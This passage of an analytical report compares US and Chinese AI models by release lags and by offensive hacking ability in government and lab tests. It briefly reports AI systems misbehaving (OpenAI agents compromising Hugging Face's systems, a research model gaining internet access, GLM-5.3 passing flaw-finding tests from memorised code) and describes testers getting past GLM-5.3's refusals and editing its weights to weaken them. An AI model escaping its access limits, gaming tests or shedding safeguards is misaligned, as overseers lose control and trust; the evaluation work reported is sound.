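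Only the difference between the two holding times matters. If both are three months, outsiders see the right lag, but three months late.

Applying this to Kimi K3's 133-day lag on the ECI requires the holding time of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI has not published. If OpenAI held it for 42 days, as long as Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from its partners, and Moonshot held Kimi K3 for two weeks, the internal lag would be 133 + 42 − 14 = 161 days, or 5.3 months. Both holding times are assumptions. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month to the gap, which would give a similar result.

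#### The same calculation for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview reached partners after 42 days, and the public waited 105 days for a model of the same class. There is no established date for a Chinese company matching it, but one estimate is scaling01's forecast of 7 March 2027.

The other candidate comes from Raschka's dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which imply that it scored above Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, Moonshot had publicly matched Mythos Preview by 23 October 2026, more than four months earlier than forecast. But scaling01's forecast used a different index, the ECI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved mostly on agent tasks, so the forecast may still prove right.

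| Assumed Chinese holding time | Internal lag if matched on 7 March 2027 | Internal lag if matched on 23 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 362 days (11.9 months) | 227 days (7.5 months) |
| 42 days | 334 days (11.0 months) | 199 days (6.5 months) |
| 105 days | 271 days (8.9 months) | 136 days (4.5 months) |

The last row assumes a Chinese holding time of 105 days, equal to the American one, so it also gives the lag between public releases. Assuming two weeks instead adds three months to the lag. But switching between the two matching dates changes the lag by more than four months, so the uncertainty about when China caught up matters more here than the uncertainty about holding times.

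The forecast date is 334 days after Mythos Preview reached partners and 271 days after Fable 5 reached the public. It is 376 days after 24 February, which is 334 plus 42, or 271 plus 105. It is easy to add 105 to 334 by mistake, which would count the nine weeks between the April and June releases twice.

The date of 24 February is also imperfect because it refers to an early version, while Anthropic's published test results are for the final one. Some of the 42 days may have gone into further training, in which case the finished model was held back for less than 42 days.

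### When a delay narrows the measured gap

Each day that the government delays an American release can shorten the measured Chinese lag by a day, without any model changing. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3's lag is counted from 9 June only because Fable 5 came out that day. If Fable 5 had never been released, the lag would be counted from the public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and would be seven days. In that scenario, it might have been 20 days if the government had not made its request to OpenAI.

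If Fable 5 had still been under export controls on 16 July and GPT-5.6 still limited to partners, the highest-ranked publicly available model on that index would have been Chinese. The export controls on Fable 5 had ended 15 days earlier, and the limit on GPT-5.6 had ended 7 days earlier.

On the ECI, however, the government's delays made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April, was 4.4 points above Kimi K3 and available throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below both GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, so its 13-day delay did not lower the American frontier. Epoch AI's table omits Fable 5's withdrawal and lists the model from 9 June without a break. So between 12 June and 1 July, the best American model that people could use was 0.8 points worse than the table shows, equal to about three weeks of progress.

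Unlike a delayed release, a pause in training slows the model's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds of delay. After its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release while it tested safeguards. A release delay narrows only the gap between US and Chinese models that outsiders can measure, but a training delay also narrows the actual gap if Chinese companies keep developing their models.

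#### Followers who learn from the leader

The formula is correct for any set of dates, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if American companies changed their holding times, because Chinese developers learn partly from released American models. They can train on those models' outputs, a method called distillation, or use the models to grade their own model's answers. They can't do either with a model that hasn't been released.

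If American companies held every model for 60 days longer, the effect would depend on how much Chinese companies rely on American releases. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on those releases at all, the measured lag would shrink by 60 days and the internal lag would stay the same, so China would only look closer. If Chinese companies can only follow what is public, and always take five months to do so, the measured lag would stay at five months and the internal lag would grow by 60 days, leaving China further behind.

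Distillation from American models probably explains some of Kimi K3's performance, but not all of it. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, but adds that nobody knows how much they help. Interconnects took Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese companies can do more than follow quickly. Fable 5 was available for only about 18 days before Moonshot's announcement, so it can't have contributed much to Kimi K3 through ordinary public access, but older American models had been available for much longer.

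Holding a model back also deprives its owner of revenue from customers, but the owner can still use it to write code, generate training data and test ideas. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5 partly by distilling Mythos Preview. If so, Mythos Preview helped produce Anthropic's next public model even though Chinese developers could not learn from Mythos Preview itself.

### Are unreleased American models months ahead?

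According to the summary in *Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?*, the commentator Nate B. Jones holds that American companies' internal models are four to six months ahead of their public ones, and that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the internal ones. The summary gives no data for either figure.

The two figures are consistent only if the lag between released models is very short. Adding four to six months to the Intelligence Index's 1.2 to 1.6 gives 5.2 to 7.6 months, which includes Jones's six to seven. Adding the same four to six months to the ECI's 4.4 to 5.3 gives 8.4 to 11.3, which is above his estimate. His calculation also leaves out any time Chinese developers hold models before release, since it compares public Chinese models with private American ones.

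Mythos Preview is the only case with enough dates to check, and it gives some support to both sides. Fable 5's score rose by about 2.5 points between July and September, so Mythos Preview's estimated score should rise to about 163.5 on the newer scale. On 24 February, the best public American model was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2. At that time, Anthropic's staff had a model about 7 points above anything the public could use, a lead equal to half a year of progress at the usual pace.

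Another American company released GPT-5.5 Pro to the public 58 days later. It scored 161.7, less than 2 points below the estimate for Mythos Preview and well within that estimate's margin of error. In general ability, the public may therefore have been only about two months behind Anthropic's staff, rather than half a year. A country's holding time at a given level of ability ends when any of its companies releases a model at that level.

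Mythos Preview may also be a poor guide to how long other models are held back. Anthropic withheld it because of a jump in ability that it described as larger than for most previous releases, so an ordinary model probably has a shorter wait. However, waits may have lengthened since the spring. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and that OpenAI held up Astra for its own safety tests.

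#### Later signs of stronger internal models

Several disclosures since then confirm that American companies use models that the public can't. In July, OpenAI described an internal general-purpose model that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about two months earlier. Staff were using it under monitoring, and OpenAI temporarily suspended their access after it behaved in unwanted ways. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, and that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

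On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography based on the work of an internal Claude model. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack on a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and that the proofs are machine-checked.

These results are impressive, but they don't measure a lead in months. A company can get more from a model by giving it more computing time, better tools or a mathematician who chooses promising problems. None of the three disclosures includes an ECI score or a date of first internal use, so the formula can't be applied. An internal model may also be specialized. The OpenAI model that disproved the conjecture was built to work alone for very long periods, and such a model could be far ahead on one kind of task but only slightly ahead on others.

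scaling01 made a bolder claim in July, that talk of China catching up would stop if Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which had "presumably finished training". Both appeared within seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the first limited release of GPT-6 Astra two days later. The guess about stronger models in preparation was therefore right. Whether they were finished in July is doubtful in OpenAI's case, since the company says that it delayed parts of Astra's development during the summer.

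#### The missing Chinese dates

Even less is known about the Chinese side. Moonshot said in its announcement that, late in development, an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing low-level code for graphics processors. So Moonshot, too, had a useful version of its model before the public did. It did not say when this work took place, so the gap before release could have been anything from days to months.

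The 11 days between Kimi K3's announcement and the date SemiAnalysis gives for the release of its weights don't count as time held back before release, because anyone could already use the model through Moonshot's service.

A reasonable guess is that Chinese companies hold their models for less time. They appear to do less safety testing, they face no American-style restrictions on release, and a company behind the leaders gains a lot from showing quickly that it has caught up. These reasons apply more to Moonshot and similar companies than to ByteDance or Alibaba, which could use a strong model in their own products long before offering it to others. The gap between released models therefore probably understates the American lead. An upward correction of one to three months would fit the Mythos dates and a short Chinese hold. A correction of four to six months would require longer American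 holds than any company has documented.

### What developers could disclose

Companies could remove much of the guesswork about how long a model was held back by publishing the day staff could first use it and the day its final version was ready. Anthropic has published the first date for Mythos Preview. Moonshot could do the same for Kimi K3 without revealing how the model works. Companies would have to define the dates the same way, because an early version at one may be much rougher than at another.

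Researchers can't tell from dates alone how good an internal model is. Epoch AI could score one if its developer gave it private access, as Anthropic already does for outside safety testers. That would replace the converted estimate of 161 with a measured score. The US government can learn more because CAISI tests some American models before release, but it has no such access to unreleased Chinese models.

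At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a cheaper option, in which companies would agree on limits to how capable their models may become. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss described in the section on Ergo, so a lower value means better prediction. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on such measures.

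A company can publish an unreleased model's perplexity without letting anyone use the model. If every company tested on the same hidden text and dated its results, the figures could show how far ahead internal models are at predicting text, though not at other skills. Kaplan warns that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Amazon's comparison supports the first point, since Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro were practically tied at predicting code but almost three months apart on the Progress Index.

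## Hacking ability: tests in which open release is itself the concern

Comparing a closed American model with an open Chinese one is a poor way to compare the two countries, but it suits one question about hacking. When a closed model becomes able to break into computer networks, security officials want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same. That depends on open release. The developer's country matters much less, because an attack on a hospital does the same harm wherever the attacker's model was made.

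A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw a model. It permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. This time starts when defenders get access, even if only a few selected partners have it. It ends when the open model's weights are released, rather than when its developer opens a paid service that it can still monitor.

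The developer's country determines which government could stop a release. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. If the final rules cover model weights, an American model could become the best downloadable one for hacking.

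### Four to seven months in the British tests

AISI tested the hacking ability of two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

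The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so the published range of four to seven months fits only one of the two open models, GLM-5.2.

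Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the lag had since shortened. But this measure is backward-looking, so it doesn't yet reflect Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured.

### Kimi K3 and the newest American models

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, also from July, shows how far ahead the leading American models had moved. Its main test was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. In each, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and builds the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached, averaged over the tasks. The highest milestone is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives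 the exact percentages below.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with full success | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs. The simulated network has no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

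The 44-point gap on ExploitBench mostly separates the newest American models from all others, including slightly older American ones, so it doesn't imply a long lag. In its earlier report on GLM-5.2, CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38%. Kimi K3 scored only a little below the last two. A closed model had passed Kimi K3's score by 7 April at the latest, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Kimi K3's weights came out 111 days later, so defenders had at least three and a half months to prepare for a model of its level.

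### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the next strong open model, GLM-5.3, less than three weeks later, on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open models on Epoch AI's hacking index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building attacks rather than finding flaws.

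Anthropic's own tests suggest a shorter lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, anyone could download a model roughly as good at this task as Mythos Preview 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic's partners first got access to Mythos Preview. This lag would match Barry's estimate if Barry counted back from October rather than from the model's release.

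Z.ai and Anthropic both have an interest in GLM-5.3 looking dangerous, because Z.ai wants customers for a capable model and Anthropic sells controlled access as the safer alternative. Still, Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 (54.4%, according to KrASIA) is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 trailed the newest closed models at building attacks, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. It did not trail at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on a test called CyberGym to Mythos 5's 83.8%. Models can score higher on tests of this kind by remembering code from training. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the testing company Irregular reports that it planted flaws in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular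 has seen the same in closed models, so memory may inflate the scores of both groups.

### What a cheap model adds

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method of measuring task length to 291 hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Task length doubled in about the same time, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. But giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, that would more than make up for the twofold difference.

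Open models also make such budgets affordable. One full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far than the other two. In later tests by the evaluation company Vals, however, a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated networks, against 81% for an OpenAI model with restricted access. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* puts the cost of an attempt at $2 to $3 for DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

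### Models tested without their filters

In the joint assessment, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that a developer runs around a closed model to block dangerous requests, so a member of the public would not get the same scores. CAISI also switched off these safeguards for the American models in its tests of GLM-5.2, but left every model's trained-in refusals in place. A downloaded model comes without its developer's outside filters, so these tests compare one set of weights with another.

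That is the right comparison for estimating preparation time, because it sets what trusted defenders can use now against what anyone will be able to download later. But for an attacker choosing a tool today, the product matters more than the underlying model, and open models may be the more useful products.

On ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to continue, although it had refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused no offensive hacking task in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. In Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their filters on.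 Anthropic also edited the weights of GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

A closed model that scores 76% in laboratory tests may still be less useful to a criminal than an open one that scores 32%, as long as the closed model's filters work. In June, US officials restricted access to Fable 5 because they were worried about people bypassing its filters.

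### The missing American open models

AISI's published comparison and the joint assessment include no American open model. The most recent result for such a model is from 2025, when CAISI tested gpt-oss on two older hacking benchmarks.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US, closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 | 45.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China, open-weight) | 50.5 | 40.0 | 45.3 |

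On average, the American open model and the Chinese one scored the same, about 24 points below GPT-5. So, at least in 2025, the gap in hacking was not unique to Chinese models. There are no comparable results for 2026. Amazon published Ergo only in December, and none of the twelve results it released with the model is for hacking.

The omission can only make the lag look too long as a measure of preparation time, because a better American open model would shorten it. The effect is probably small, since no American open model came near the top of the general rankings before Ergo.

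### Why open models score lower

A developer that plans to publish its weights may deliberately make a model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the text it used midway through training and from its reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general programming. The finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

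Since the two versions were otherwise similar, weaker engineering or a shortage of chips can't explain the difference. Judging Moonshot's ability by Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score would therefore underrate the company, and using that score to measure China's lag would mistake a safety decision for a lack of technical ability. But the filter doesn't explain Kimi K3's low score in July, because Moonshot only introduced the filter with the later model.

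OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the initial training data for gpt-oss, especially material on biological hazards, by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. This may have removed some hacking material too, but OpenAI describes no filter aimed at it. The smaller size of gpt-oss is a more likely reason for most of its 24-point deficit.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn programming and office work but see few examples of attacks.

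But ordinary differences in ability explain most of Kimi K3's result. GPT-5.5 is about 1 ECI point above Kimi K3 in general ability, and it scored 41% on ExploitBench with its filters off. That leaves a gap of 8 or 9 points for distillation to explain, rather than 44. The gap may be nearer 12, because GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the joint assessment than in CAISI's earlier run. Moonshot putting less effort into hacking could explain even a 12-point gap, without any copying from Claude.

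GLM-5.2 fits the distillation account even less well. CAISI found it about six months behind in general ability but only about four months behind in hacking. If a lack of attack examples were holding back Chinese models across the board, one would expect GLM-5.2 to be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

GLM-5.2's successor also shows how much a developer can change by training for longer. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's test, so the earlier score can't have been the limit of what the base model could learn. It is less clear how far Z.ai intended this improvement. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model for hacking, while Z.ai's announcement called these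 abilities "emergent".

These results can't show where Z.ai's or Moonshot's training data came from. Testing the distillation account would require seeing that data, or comparing versions of Kimi K3 trained with and without Claude's answers, as Moonshot did for its filter.

Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Closed models set that frontier, so the company could still publish a model far better at hacking than any other open one. OpenAI used a stricter comparison for biological risk before it released gpt-oss, checking whether the model would go beyond other open models. Under either comparison, one careful company can't lengthen the preparation time, because that time ends when the first developer publishes a model with the ability in question. People could already download GLM-5.3 by the time Moonshot filtered Kimi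 K3.1 Pro.
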